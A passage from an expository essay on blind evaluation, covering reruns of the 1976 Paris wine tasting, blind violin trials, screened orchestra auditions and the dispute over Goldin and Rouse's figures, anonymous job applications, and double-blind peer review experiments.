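The Californian winemaker Robert Hodgson used repeat ratings to tell inconsistent judges from those whose ratings were merely unusual. In a study published in 2008, he gave judges at the California State Fair wine competition three glasses from the same bottle, hidden among the other wines in a large flight. Only about one judge in ten kept all three glasses within the same medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine medals ranging from bronze to gold.

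In 2009 Hodgson compared the results of thirteen American wine competitions. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won at least one gold medal, and 84% of those gold-medal winners received no award in at least one other competition. Some of this variation may reflect different panels' preferences rather than noise. Even so, nine people tasting twenty wines in one session probably could not reliably separate wines a fraction of a point apart. Spurrier warned reporters that a second tasting would give different results.

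### Repeating the tasting

People have repeated the Paris tasting many times. In January 1978, about a hundred mostly American tasters tried the same wines blind at the Vintners Club in San Francisco. Stag's Leap again won the reds, but Heitz Martha's Vineyard, ninth in Paris, came second. Chalone beat Montelena by a tenth of a point in the whites.

Two blind tastings in 1986 used only the reds. The panels tasted mostly the same wines but chose different winners. At the magazine *Wine Spectator*, six American judges put Heitz first and Stag's Leap fourth, and the best French wine was sixth. In New York later that year, eight American judges put Clos du Val first, although it had been eighth in Paris. Stag's Leap came sixth and Haut-Brion last of nine.

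These tastings help to answer one French objection. Frank Prial of the *New York Times*, among others, had said in 1976 that it was unfair to compare Stag's Leap, which matured early, with a young Mouton that might need twenty years to reach its best. Ten years later, Californian wines took the first two places at both tastings. *California triumphs again at Judgment of Paris re-run* (2006) reports that California won again when two panels of nine judges tasted the same reds in London and Napa, even though the French wines had by then had thirty more years to mature.

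But the later tastings did not closely repeat the first. The judges in 1978 and 1986 were mainly Americans, and Taber knows of no public rerun with French judges. The original result was also well known by then. Tasters who didn't know which wine was in which glass could still recognise a Californian style and favour it, although several of the New York judges said they had trouble telling the two countries' wines apart.

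For the fiftieth anniversary in 2026, James and Marie Suckling served the original wines blind in San Francisco. *Judgment of Paris Revisited* (2026) reports that the 1970 Heitz won, followed by the 1971 Ridge. In Nashville, according to Grand Cru Direct's *The Judgment of Paris*, an audience and a professional panel tasted nineteen of the original twenty wines. The wines were by then more than fifty years old, and differences in storage may have mattered as much as differences in winemaking. The tastings therefore show how well particular bottles have lasted rather than how good the wines were in 1976.

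The University of California, Davis, held a similar tasting with different wines. Producers from several countries submitted nearly 300 current wines, and two blind rounds reduced them to 25 finalists. Sixteen critics, sommeliers, teachers and winemakers then tasted the finalists in random order. Robert Mondavi Institute's *Vine to Mind 2026* (2026) explains that the organisers ranked the wines and used confidence intervals to decide which differences were real. In Paris, Kahn had complained that good Californian wines always followed poor ones and benefited from the contrast. Taber replies that the order was random, but that solves the problem only if each judge gets a separate random order.

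Critics' ratings of the same producers' later wines provide a separate check on the 1976 result. When ratings of the 1977 to 2016 vintages are adjusted for how each region did in a given year, Stag's Leap ranks eighth of the ten red-wine producers. Haut-Brion, Léoville Las Cases, Mouton and Ridge rank highest. The judges may have overrated Stag's Leap in 1976, or 1973 may have been an unusually good year for it, and we can't tell which from these ratings. Critics don't always taste blind, so famous names may have raised the French producers' ratings.

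### What the tasting refuted, and what it left open

The 1976 Paris tasting is good evidence against what many people believed at the time, that the best French wines were plainly superior and an expert could taste the difference. Expert French judges, tasting blind, scored two Californian whites well above two of the four white Burgundies. They also scored a Californian red, Stag's Leap, level with three of the most admired wines in Bordeaux, including Mouton. Stag's Leap was selling for $7.49 at a Chicago shop where Mouton cost $25.

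Stag's Leap and Mouton were too close to separate, but even a tie casts doubt on the belief that French wine was obviously superior. If the difference had been obvious by taste, the judges should have been able to separate the two wines.

The tasting did not show that Californian wines were better than French ones. The French reds did better as a group, and the two countries' whites were about level. California also had six of the ten wines in each flight, so if chance alone had decided the order, Californian wines would have won a given flight 60% of the time and both flights 36% of the time. Spurrier picked Californian wines he wanted to introduce to the judges and French wines he expected to win, so neither group was a random sample of its country's production.

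Spurrier asked the judges to score the wines, not to guess where they came from, and nobody counted how often they could tell which were French. People often say that they couldn't, and there are stories of mistakes. Malkiel (2024), in *Tastings at Tea Time*, repeats one about an expert who declared a famous French wine "definitely California", and Northeast Indiana Public Radio (2016) tells of a judge who took a Napa Chardonnay for a French wine. A few mistakes don't show that the judges were guessing at random. Kahn did ask for her scorecard back, which suggests that she, at least, had not meant to put Californian wines first in both flights.

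A 2012 tasting in Princeton, with nine judges and wines from France and New Jersey, had similar results. The New Jersey wines were mostly far cheaper, but Blind Taste (2012) reports that only one of the twenty wines, a white Burgundy, did better than chance could explain. One judge still ranked that wine last. As in Paris, this is a reason to doubt that the expensive French wines were obviously better, but it doesn't prove that the wines were equal, because a small panel that disagrees a lot can easily miss real differences.

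The Paris tasting also doesn't show how much the labels would have affected the scores, because no one scored the same wines with the labels showing. Experiments with price labels make that comparison. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave twenty people what they said were five Cabernet Sauvignons at different prices. There were only three wines, and two of them appeared twice. People liked the same wine more when it had the higher price, and brain scans showed more activity in an area associated with pleasure. When they tasted the wines again later without prices, the difference disappeared.

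The price may have changed how much they enjoyed the wine, not just what they said about it. If so, a blind tasting leaves out something that drinkers enjoy. It is still the right way to judge the wine itself. Also in 2008, Robin Goldstein and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that, on average, people without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. People with training showed no such preference, and may have slightly preferred the expensive ones.

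Researchers have run better-controlled blind trials with violins. In 2012 Claudia Fritz, Joseph Curtin and colleagues reported a trial in which 21 violinists wore dark goggles and compared three new violins with two by Antonio Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. The most popular violin was new and the least popular was a Stradivari, although many players believe that the instruments Stradivari made around 1700 sound better than any modern violin. In a second trial, reported in 2014, ten soloists had more time to play twelve instruments, partly in a concert hall. Six chose a new violin as the one they would most like to use in place of their own.

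Fritz and her colleagues also asked the soloists to guess whether the instruments were old or new, and the soloists did no better than chance. Spurrier had not asked his judges to guess the wines' origins. In a third study, published in 2017, listeners in Paris and New York also generally preferred the new violins, and could not tell them from the old ones. These trials are better evidence than the Paris tasting that experts can fail to recognise a famous source. But like the tasting, they used only a few examples from each side, and the researchers picked the new violins from a larger group, so the results don't show that new violins are generally better than Stradivari's.

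## Did blind auditions and anonymous applications make hiring fairer?

The best-known evidence that blinding reduces discrimination comes from orchestra auditions in which the player is hidden from the people deciding whom to hire. Until the 1970s, the music director of a major American orchestra picked most of its members, and most of the candidates were male students of a small group of teachers. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how orchestras began to advertise openings widely and committees of players took over much of the judging. A position that once drew fewer than 20 candidates might now draw more than 100. A committee could still recognise a favourite by sight or from a résumé, so most orchestras also put up a screen.

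According to Fang and O'Flaherty's *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (2020), players and their unions wanted blind auditions to curb the music director's power; helping women was not the main purpose. The Boston Symphony Orchestra adopted a screen in 1952, for reasons that remain unknown. In 1968 Earl Madison, a Black cellist, sued the New York Philharmonic, arguing that auditions without a screen were discriminatory. The case ended with a finding that the orchestra had discriminated in hiring substitutes but not permanent players.

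Women had reason to want a screen too. None of the five highest-ranked American orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980, and several famous conductors said openly that women played less well. Goldin and Rouse quote a remark attributed to Zubin Mehta, who led the New York Philharmonic from 1978 to 1990: "I just don't think women should be in an orchestra." Yet about 45% of the players the Philharmonic hired during his tenure were women, so conductors' remarks don't reliably show how their orchestras hired.

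### How a screened audition works

Candidates send in a résumé and often a recording. Those who play live usually face three rounds. The preliminary round eliminates weak candidates, and the committee can advance any number of players. Candidates who pass the semifinal are generally good enough to hire. The music director joins the committee for the final, which usually produces one winner.

In a screened round, each candidate has a number, and only the orchestra's personnel manager can match it to a name. The screen may be a large cloth that lets sound through. Some orchestras lay a carpet to muffle footsteps, or the manager asks a woman to take off her shoes and makes the sound of footsteps himself. Candidates play set excerpts for five to ten minutes, which leaves little room for a recognisable personal style. Musicians and managers told Goldin and Rouse that committee members who try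 to guess who is playing are usually wrong. Goldin and Rouse did not test this, but it is plausible for short, required excerpts.

Orchestra hiring is rarely blind throughout. In the records Goldin and Rouse collected, 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals used a screen, but only 17% of finals did. Fang and O'Flaherty add that orchestras see names when they sort the résumés, and that the winner often has to play with the orchestra for a trial period before being hired. A screen used only in the early rounds keeps candidates from being eliminated there because of who they are, but the music director can still see the finalists.

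### Comparing the same musician with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse obtained the audition records of eight major American orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995. Their sample has 7,065 people and 588 audition rounds. It contains 14,121 "person-rounds", each being one musician's appearance in one round. They also used concert programmes to trace who joined eleven orchestras.

In the simplest comparison of preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women's success rate was 4.8 percentage points below men's with a screen and 1.2 points above it without one. But different women may have entered the two kinds of audition. If screens encouraged women who would otherwise not have auditioned, and these women were weaker players on average, women's success rate with a screen would fall even if committees had become fairer.

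Goldin and Rouse dealt with this by comparing musicians with themselves, a method called individual fixed effects. In simplified form, their model is

chance of advancing = a + gB + d(F × B) + other factors

where a is a separate baseline for each musician, B is 1 if the round has a screen and 0 if it doesn't, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The baseline absorbs everything about a musician that stays the same, including lasting differences in ability. The screen changes a man's chance by g and a woman's by g + d, so d measures how much more it helps women than men. If committees had been marking women down, d should be positive.

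The percentages below are for musicians who played both with and without a screen. The last column gives d in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. This estimate is adjusted for the year, the size of the round, the musician's previous auditions and other factors.

| Round | Women advancing: screen / no screen | Men advancing: screen / no screen | Extra benefit to women, d |
|---|---|---|---|
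| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% / 19.3% | 20.2% / 22.5% | +11.1 (6.7) |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% / 13.3% | 8.3% / 0% | −2.5 (25.1) |
| Semifinal | 38.5% / 56.8% | 36.8% / 29.5% | −23.5 (13.3) |
| Final | 23.5% / 8.7% | 0% / 13.3% | +33.1 (18.1) |

An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, and none of these estimates is that large. Goldin and Rouse describe the benefits in the final and in preliminaries without a semifinal as significant. Both would pass a looser test with a 10 percent false-positive rate, but so would the semifinal result, which is in the opposite direction.

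The full sample is large, but only musicians who played the same kind of round both with and without a screen help to estimate d. They account for 639 person-rounds in preliminaries without a semifinal, 223 in semifinals and just 67 in finals. The percentages for finals are based on four women winning out of 17 with a screen and two out of 23 without one. If one of those four women had lost, the success rate with a screen would have dropped from 23.5% to 17.6%.

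Goldin and Rouse found the semifinal result in different periods, orchestras and instruments, so they did not dismiss it as chance. They suggest it may reflect a form of affirmative action, since a committee that wants more women in the final can favour them in the semifinal only if it can see which candidates are women. This is a guess about motives, but a reasonable one. If it is right, the screen removed a bias against women in some rounds and a preference for them in the semifinal.

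Across whole auditions, the screen raised a woman's chance of being hired by an estimated 1.1 percentage points more than a man's, with a standard error of 1.3. The true effect could be zero or large enough to matter, because fewer than 3% of candidates were hired. Goldin and Rouse calculate that if women rose from 20% to 30% of candidates, raising each woman's chance of being hired by only 2.2 points would increase women's share of new hires from 10% to 35%.

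The concert programmes gave a larger estimate, that blind auditions raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points. This would explain 30% of the rise in women's share of new hires from before 1970 to the 1990s. But the standard error was about three-quarters the size of the estimate, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one that explains most of the rise.

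### Where the "50 percent" came from

The study's most famous finding is that a screen makes a woman 50% more likely to advance. The figure almost certainly comes from the top row of the table, since 28.6 is 48% more than 19.3. *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (Flam, 2019) reports that Claudia Goldin told a journalist the figure came from people who had auditioned both ways and that it applied only to certain stages.

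The gap between 19.3% and 28.6% is 9.3 points, with a standard error of about 6 points if the two groups are treated as independent. The true effect could therefore range from slightly lowering a woman's chances to doubling them.

The 50% figure lost its qualifications as it spread. The abstract of the working paper, *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 1997), limited it to "certain preliminary rounds". The 2000 version's abstract left the figure out and warned of large standard errors, though the conclusion still included it. Princeton University's *Blind orchestra auditions better for women, study finds* dropped "certain". Hot Air (2019) then reported that orchestras with blind auditions were 50% more likely to *hire* women, a claim the study never made.

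### The dispute of 2019

In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019), a critique of the study, the Danish data scientist Jonatan Pallesen pointed out that women did worse behind the screen in the simple comparison, and that the fixed-effects results varied widely from round to round. One test for the final had a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. It tested whether the screen changed a woman's own chances, not whether it helped her more than a man. Because it was one of eight tests in the same set, any of which could pass by chance, Pallesen multiplied the p-value by eight and got 0.33.

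Multiplying the p-value by eight is too strict, because the tests covered four kinds of round, each analysed twice with different adjustments. Multiplying by four still gives 0.17, so Pallesen's conclusion holds. His point about the simple comparison is weaker, because Goldin and Rouse had reported that comparison themselves and explained why it could mislead, though they had not proved their explanation. Fang and O'Flaherty write that Goldin and Rouse's study established that screens brought in more female candidates, but Goldin and Rouse say in a footnote that they could not show that screens had changed the pool.

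The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Pallesen's critique in May. In passages that Hot Air quotes, he wrote that the data were "too noisy to form any strong conclusions" and that the 50% figure should not have appeared in the conclusion without a standard error. He also objected to Goldin and Rouse's statement that nearly all their estimates were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter in practice. Small, noisy samples often produce large estimates by chance, so a large estimate can still be imprecise.

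Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute brought the criticism to a wider audience that October in the *Wall Street Journal*. Some commentators then treated the study as discredited. Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), whose author had pointed out the study's mixed results two years earlier, argued that this went too far. It noted that nobody had found fraud or failed to replicate the result, and that all the evidence against the strong version of the claim came from the paper itself. Flam made the related point that data too noisy to prove an effect do not disprove it.

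Goldin and Rouse had also conceded in their conclusion that some of their main estimates did not pass standard tests of significance, that one persistent result went in the opposite direction, and that they relied on "the weight of the evidence". It is hard to give that evidence much weight when the semifinal result is about as strong statistically as the favourable ones. The study doesn't establish a substantial benefit to women, though its results are compatible with one.

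### Newer evidence from orchestras

Other researchers can't settle the dispute by reanalysing the audition records, because the records are confidential. The best new evidence comes from *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), which uses records of 322 hiring competitions at 13 French orchestras between 2001 and 2021. The study examines whether the effect of a screen depends on the share of the instrument's players who are women, which in France ranges from 1% to 85%.

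The researchers left out first rounds, where many candidates fall well short of the standard. They used only rounds whose candidates had passed a blind round, so that bias in an earlier round would not affect who was left. They then picked one performance per musician at random, which gave 1,339 performances.

The screen's effect depended on the share of women among an instrument's players (significant at the 1% level). In the model, when 10% of the players are women, a woman's odds of passing a round are about 1.5 times a man's with a screen and about half a man's without one. When 75% are women, her odds are a little over half a man's with a screen and about twice a man's without one. When the balance is more even, the screen makes little difference to either sex.

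Juries that could see the candidates therefore seem to have favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. Parodi and colleagues suggest that candidates of the rarer sex do better behind the screen because only the most able and determined get that far. A girl who is a mediocre trombonist may give up sooner than a boy of the same ability. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, since the difference between instruments in blind rounds alone was only marginally significant.

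The French study is a better test of bias than the American one, but it is not a randomised experiment, because orchestras chose when to use screens. Parodi and colleagues assume that musicians don't choose competitions based on whether there is a screen, because permanent jobs are too scarce to skip any. If screens in America also helped female trombonists and male flautists, Goldin and Rouse's averages could have hidden this, because the two effects might largely cancel out for women overall.

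Fang and O'Flaherty studied race instead of sex, using surnames to identify Asian musicians in eight American orchestras up to 1995. Seven of the orchestras had adopted screens. Screens raised the Asian share of an orchestra by about 0.57 percentage points, or roughly half a player in an orchestra of 100. The relative effect on hiring was much larger, with about four times as many Asian musicians hired under blind auditions. Such a large ratio is possible because the numbers were small; even in recent years, orchestras rarely had more than five or six Asian members.

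The analysis allowed for changes over time that affected every orchestra equally, such as the growing number of Asian musicians with Western classical training. But it had no data on who auditioned, so it can't separate fairer judging from an increase in Asian candidates. Fang and O'Flaherty reply that more candidates may have auditioned because they expected fairer treatment, which would also be a benefit of the screen. The margin of error is probably too small as well, because an orchestra's membership changes little from year to year, and 463 yearly observations of eight orchestras therefore contain far less information than 463 independent observations would.

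In July 2020 Anthony Tommasini, the chief classical music critic of the *New York Times*, argued that orchestras should stop auditioning players behind screens. Only 1.8% of players in top American ensembles were Black and 2.5% were Latino, according to a 2014 study quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *In view of continuing racial disparities, should orchestras eliminate “blind” auditions?* (2020). The New York Philharmonic had one Black player at the time of its 1969 discrimination case and one in 2020. Tommasini thought there were now so many excellent candidates that orchestras could consider their backgrounds without lowering the standard. In a passage reprinted in Legal Insurrection's *NY Times Chief Classical Music Critic*, he called removing the screen "a crucial step" toward making orchestras look more like their communities.

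The figures show that screens have not made orchestras representative, but not that screens are the obstacle, because they leave out how many Black and Latino musicians auditioned and how far they got. A screen can't help someone who never had lessons or couldn't afford to travel to the audition. Removing it would let a committee favour underrepresented musicians, but also its own students, which is what players originally wanted to prevent. If most finals still take place without a screen, as they did in Goldin and Rouse's records, orchestras can already consider a finalist's background. Removing the screen from earlier rounds would matter mainly if qualified Black and Latino candidates were being eliminated in those rounds.

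### When anonymous applications backfired

Tommasini's argument holds only if some judges would use a candidate's identity to help people whom orchestras had long excluded. Two experiments with job applications suggest this can happen.

The French public employment service ran a programme that removed identifying details from the résumés it sent to employers. It randomly assigned firms that agreed to take part to receive either anonymous résumés or ones with names. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that these firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

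They attribute the result partly to the firms having volunteered. An employer who agrees to such a programme may already be trying to treat minority candidates well, while one who discriminates has reason to refuse. Random assignment makes the result trustworthy for the firms that took part, but the result is weak evidence about those that stayed out, where anonymity might have helped most.

Their other explanation is that anonymity stopped employers from making allowances for a minority candidate's weaker résumé. Suppose that a long gap in employment usually means a majority candidate is 3 points worse at the job, but a minority candidate is only 1 point worse, because discrimination causes many of the minority candidates' gaps. If 80% of the applicants with such a gap belong to the majority, an employer who can't tell the groups apart should take off the average, 2.6 points, from everyone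 with a gap. This identical treatment marks minority candidates down by 1.6 points too much and majority candidates by 0.4 points too little.

Using a candidate's group as evidence in this way is a form of statistical discrimination, though here it favours the minority. It helps only if employers know roughly how much allowance to make. An employer who allows too much will overrate minority candidates, and one who assumes the worst about them will do more harm if names are visible.

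The Australian government's behavioural economics team tested anonymous applications for senior jobs in the public service. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) expected that hiding candidates' identities would help women. More than 2,100 public servants from 15 agencies shortlisted candidates for an imaginary senior position, and were randomly assigned to see applications with or without identifying details.

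Hiding the details made women less likely to reach the shortlist, the opposite of what the team expected, according to the team leader's account in Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*. Sommers, quoted in the article, concluded that many managers already practised a mild form of affirmative action because they knew that sexism had once kept women out of senior positions.

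That is a likely reason, but a shortlist doesn't show why someone chose it. Managers may have thought that a woman with the same career as a man had overcome more to get there, as in the French explanation. They may also have wanted to look fair in an exercise where choosing a woman had no consequences for them. PM&C, the Australian prime minister's department, acknowledged that the recruitment was hypothetical and said it wanted to test what worked in real settings. In an interview with BroadAgenda, the team said its next step was to repeat the trial with a real vacancy, and that results might differ in other sectors.

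Reason presents the Australian trial as contradicting Goldin and Rouse, but both could be right. In the sum introduced earlier, S is here the shift caused by knowing who the candidate is, and blinding removes it. Hiding women's sex will help them if S is negative, as it may have been in orchestras whose conductors distrusted female players, and hurt them if S is positive, as it seems to have been among the Australian managers. Blinding can therefore have opposite effects in two workplaces, or in two rounds of the same audition.

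Whether removing a positive S, here a preference for women, makes hiring fairer depends on whether the preference corrected for records that understated women's ability. If it did, removing it makes judgments less accurate. If the records were already a fair measure and managers simply wanted more women, anonymity made their judgment of individual candidates more impartial, but also hindered a goal they may have had good reasons to pursue. Comparing the later job performance of people chosen each way could help distinguish these cases, but the vacancy was imaginary, so nobody was hired.

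A résumé mostly lists jobs and qualifications that other people decided to give the candidate, so removing the name doesn't remove the effects of any unfairness in those decisions. Auditions have less of this problem because the committee hears each candidate do a large part of the job. Unequal access to teachers and good instruments may explain why one candidate plays better than another, but the orchestra still needs someone who can play well now.

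## Does hiding authors' names make peer review fairer?

The reviewer of a scientific paper, like an orchestra's audition committee, can judge the work itself. But reviewers rarely repeat an experiment or reanalyse the data, so they take a lot on trust, and an author's reputation may seem to make up for what they haven't checked. Researchers have run more field experiments on hiding authors' names than on any other change to peer review. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, counts about 18, compared with an average of about six for each other kind of change.

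### Two early experiments

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported sending 12 published papers back to the journals that had printed them 18 to 32 months earlier. Each paper had at least one author from a top-ten psychology department. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Three journals noticed the duplication. The other nine papers went through full review, and eight were rejected, with 16 of the 18 referees recommending rejection.

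Prestige may have got the papers published the first time, but the experiment can't establish that. Nobody also resubmitted them under their original names, so the effect of the new names can't be separated from the effect of asking new referees. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine papers had faced that rate again, at least eight would have been rejected about 44% of the time. That would still reflect badly on the journals, because a paper good enough to publish would have done no better than an average submission, but the problem would be unreliable judgment rather than prestige bias.

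Boudreau adds that the papers may have looked dated by then, that some referees may have recognised them and recommended rejection without saying why, and that the invented institutes were odder than any ordinary low-ranked university. Peters and Ceci had also planned the reverse test, resubmitting rejected papers under famous names, but they had to stop after editors detected the scheme and institutions intervened.

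In 1991, the economist Rebecca Blank published a controlled experiment on about 1,500 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*. The journal removed the authors' names from every odd-numbered submission before sending it to referees, and left them on the even-numbered ones. It accepted 10.6% of the papers without names and 14.1% of those with them.

Authors from the top five departments did about equally well whether or not referees saw their names, and so did authors from low-ranked institutions. If referees had only been favouring prestige, the top group should have lost the most from anonymity. The largest drops were instead among authors from departments ranked 6 to 50, from foreign institutions and from American employers outside universities, though most of these estimates were imprecise. The top group may have lost little because referees could still recognise its most famous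 members. Referees correctly identified the author about 46% of the time, and more often when the author was well known. Women did slightly better when their names were hidden, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### One paper under three labels

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of a name much more cleanly. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. They had not posted or presented it anywhere. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. Each researcher saw only Smith's name as corresponding author, only Inoua's, or no name.

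In the main comparison, the invitations did not name an author, so reviewers agreed to read the paper before they could learn who wrote it. They knew their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was testing.

| Name on the paper | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
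| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

With only the two named groups, the experiment would have shown a gap of about 43 percentage points in recommendations to reject. The anonymous group lets us split that gap into a bonus of about 26 points for Smith and a penalty of about 17 for Inoua. Hiding the names on this paper would therefore have hurt the famous author more than it helped the unknown one.

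The anonymous rate of 48% can't be assumed to be correct, though. Reviewers who see no name may still guess who wrote a paper, and the experiment had no independent measure of this paper's quality.

Reviewers also rated the paper on six points, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them compared with no name. One point was whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could judge these directly, though a laureate's name might reasonably reassure them about data that nobody can inspect. The higher ratings look more like a general favourable impression than a careful use of evidence.

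Two other groups saw an author's name in the invitation itself. Among people who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody, and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were milder reviewers, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of the anonymous group. The penalty for an unknown author may therefore be smaller than 17 points at a journal that names the author in the invitation.

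The 534 reports give a precise estimate of how reviewers treated one paper, but they can't show how much the effect varies between papers. This paper was probably unusually sensitive to its author's name. Smith is famous for experiments on markets, which made his reputation directly relevant to a paper about speculation and economic instability. About half the anonymous reviewers wanted to reject it, so a name could have raised or lowered the rejection rate substantially. The gap in fame was also extreme, since Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The names may have suggested more than fame, because a reviewer who had never heard of Inoua could still have guessed at his age or nationality.

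### What happens with less extreme differences in prestige?

In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues looked for a similar effect across six disciplines, from astronomy to political science, and found almost no evidence of one. They asked 4,147 scientists to rate one abstract each. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, but the author was listed as working at a leading American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country.

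On a scale from 4 to 20, the estimated differences between groups were close to zero, with 99% confidence intervals that ruled out anything larger than about 0.3 points. Nielsen and colleagues also made 36 comparisons within single disciplines. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was unfavorable to the leading universities. The results were similar among scientists who correctly recalled the author's affiliation, so they can't be explained by other scientists failing to notice it.

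Only about 7% of the scientists invited took part, and people who care about fair reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Their ratings also had no consequences. But the biggest difference from Huber's experiment is probably what readers could infer from the label. Readers who saw Smith's name could consider his record in the field, but an invented author at Harvard has no record, so readers could only consider the university, which employs thousands of people of varying ability.

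Evidence from a real conference falls between these two results. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split a computer science conference's programme committee into members who could see who wrote each paper and members who couldn't. Two members from each group reviewed each of about 500 papers. Seeing the authors multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a paper had a 40% chance of a positive recommendation with its authors hidden, showing them would raise that chance to about 52% for a famous author and 58% for a top company.

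Some of this may be due to who reviewed which paper. Committee members bid for the papers they wanted to review, and the organisers used the bids to assign papers. Members who could see authors' names made 22% fewer bids and favoured papers from top institutions. So one reviewer may have chosen a paper because she already admired the author's work, and another because the title sounded interesting. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, also points to later criticism of the study's design and statistical methods. The experiment is good evidence about the whole process of choosing and reviewing papers, but weaker evidence about how a reviewer reacts to an author's name.

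Personal fame within a field seems to matter more than a university's general standing. In a 2016 study described by Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and colleagues sent an invented paper to reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. The 119 who completed a review were significantly more favourable when they could see that the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

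### Do women and minority applicants benefit?

The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names in 2001. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* compared it with four journals that still showed names and found no evidence that the policy had increased female authorship. The journal's share of papers with a woman as first author did rise after the change, which people often cite as a success for blind review, but women's share was rising elsewhere too.

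Randomised experiments have given mixed results. In Tomkins's experiment, seeing the authors multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 0.78 for papers with a female author. This effect was not significant on its own, but the researchers found a significant disadvantage when they pooled it with earlier studies. Boudreau reports that Fox and colleagues (2023) found about the same gap between men's and women's papers with and without names at the journal *Functional Ecology*. Hiding names lowered scores there mainly for authors from rich countries and countries with high English proficiency. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 145 journals in which women did better when reviewers knew who they were.

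Grant applications are harder to anonymise because funders usually want to know whether applicants can carry out the work. In 2021 Nakamura and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They compared 400 from Black researchers with 400 from white researchers that had received similar scores in the original review. When new reviewers could see who had applied, the white researchers' applications scored higher on average. Redacting the applicants' identities narrowed the gap, mostly by lowering the white researchers' scores. But the effect of redaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that it helped Black applicants. The new scores also had no effect on funding decisions.

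Writing style can also affect scores when names are hidden. Julian Kolev and colleagues reported in 2019 that women's proposals to the Gates Foundation received lower scores than men's, even though reviewers couldn't see who had written them. Men tended to use broader words and women more specialised ones, and reviewers preferred the broader words. Once the researchers allowed for wording, the gap was no longer significant. The wording that earned high scores did not predict better research.

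In the sum introduced earlier, this is part of B, the systematic error unrelated to any source cue. Reviewers can put women at a disadvantage without knowing or guessing an applicant's sex, by preferring a style that men use more often. But the evidence is a correlation, and the women's proposals may have differed in some other way that went along with their wording. A stronger test would compare reviewers' scores for the same proposals written in both styles.

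### When the name leaks, or the author chooses

Researchers call it unblinding when a reviewer discovers or correctly guesses the hidden author. Blank's figure of 46% is high. In two medical trials of the 1990s, about a quarter of reviewers worked out who the authors were. Shah describes three computer science conferences where reviewers offered a guess in only 14% to 30% of reviews, but named at least one author correctly in 72% to 85% of those. At two other conferences, more than a third of reviewers admitted to searching online for a paper they had to review. Language models can now sometimes name the author of an unsigned text.

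When reviewers recognise an author despite blinding, experiments underestimate how much fully hiding names would change scores. Suppose hiding a famous name would lower a paper's score by one point, but 40% of reviewers recognise the author and score the paper as if they had seen the name. The experiment will then show an average drop of only 0.6 points. Such recognition is also unfair to unknown authors, because well-known authors are easier to recognise and may keep some of the advantage of their names.

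IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, encouraged authors to anonymise their submissions but didn't require it. Authors did so for 22% of papers, compared with 12% at the *Nature* journals under a similar policy. Shah reports that acceptance rose by 5.6% for papers by low-prestige authors and fell by 4.6% for papers by mid-prestige authors. It fell by less for the most prestigious authors, and that fall was not significant.

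Because anonymity was voluntary and the most prestigious authors were less likely to choose it, reviewers could take a missing name as a sign that the author was unknown. If everyone reasoned this way, anonymity would protect nobody. But low-prestige authors did gain from it, which suggests that reviewers at IOP didn't draw this conclusion very strongly, perhaps because many well-known authors had also left their names off.

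### Does blind review pick better papers?

These experiments mostly test fairness in the sense of impartiality. Impartial selection doesn't guarantee that the best papers are chosen, since a lottery would be perfectly impartial. Testing whether blind reviewers choose better papers, which is a question of validity, requires a separate measure of quality.

An early experiment tested whether hiding authors' names improved the quality of reviews. In 1990 McNutt and colleagues sent each of 127 manuscripts to two reviewers for a medical journal and hid the names from one of them. Editors who didn't know which reviewers had seen the names gave the blind reviews an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the others 3.1. The manuscripts' authors noticed no difference, and the two groups of reviewers made similar recommendations about publication.

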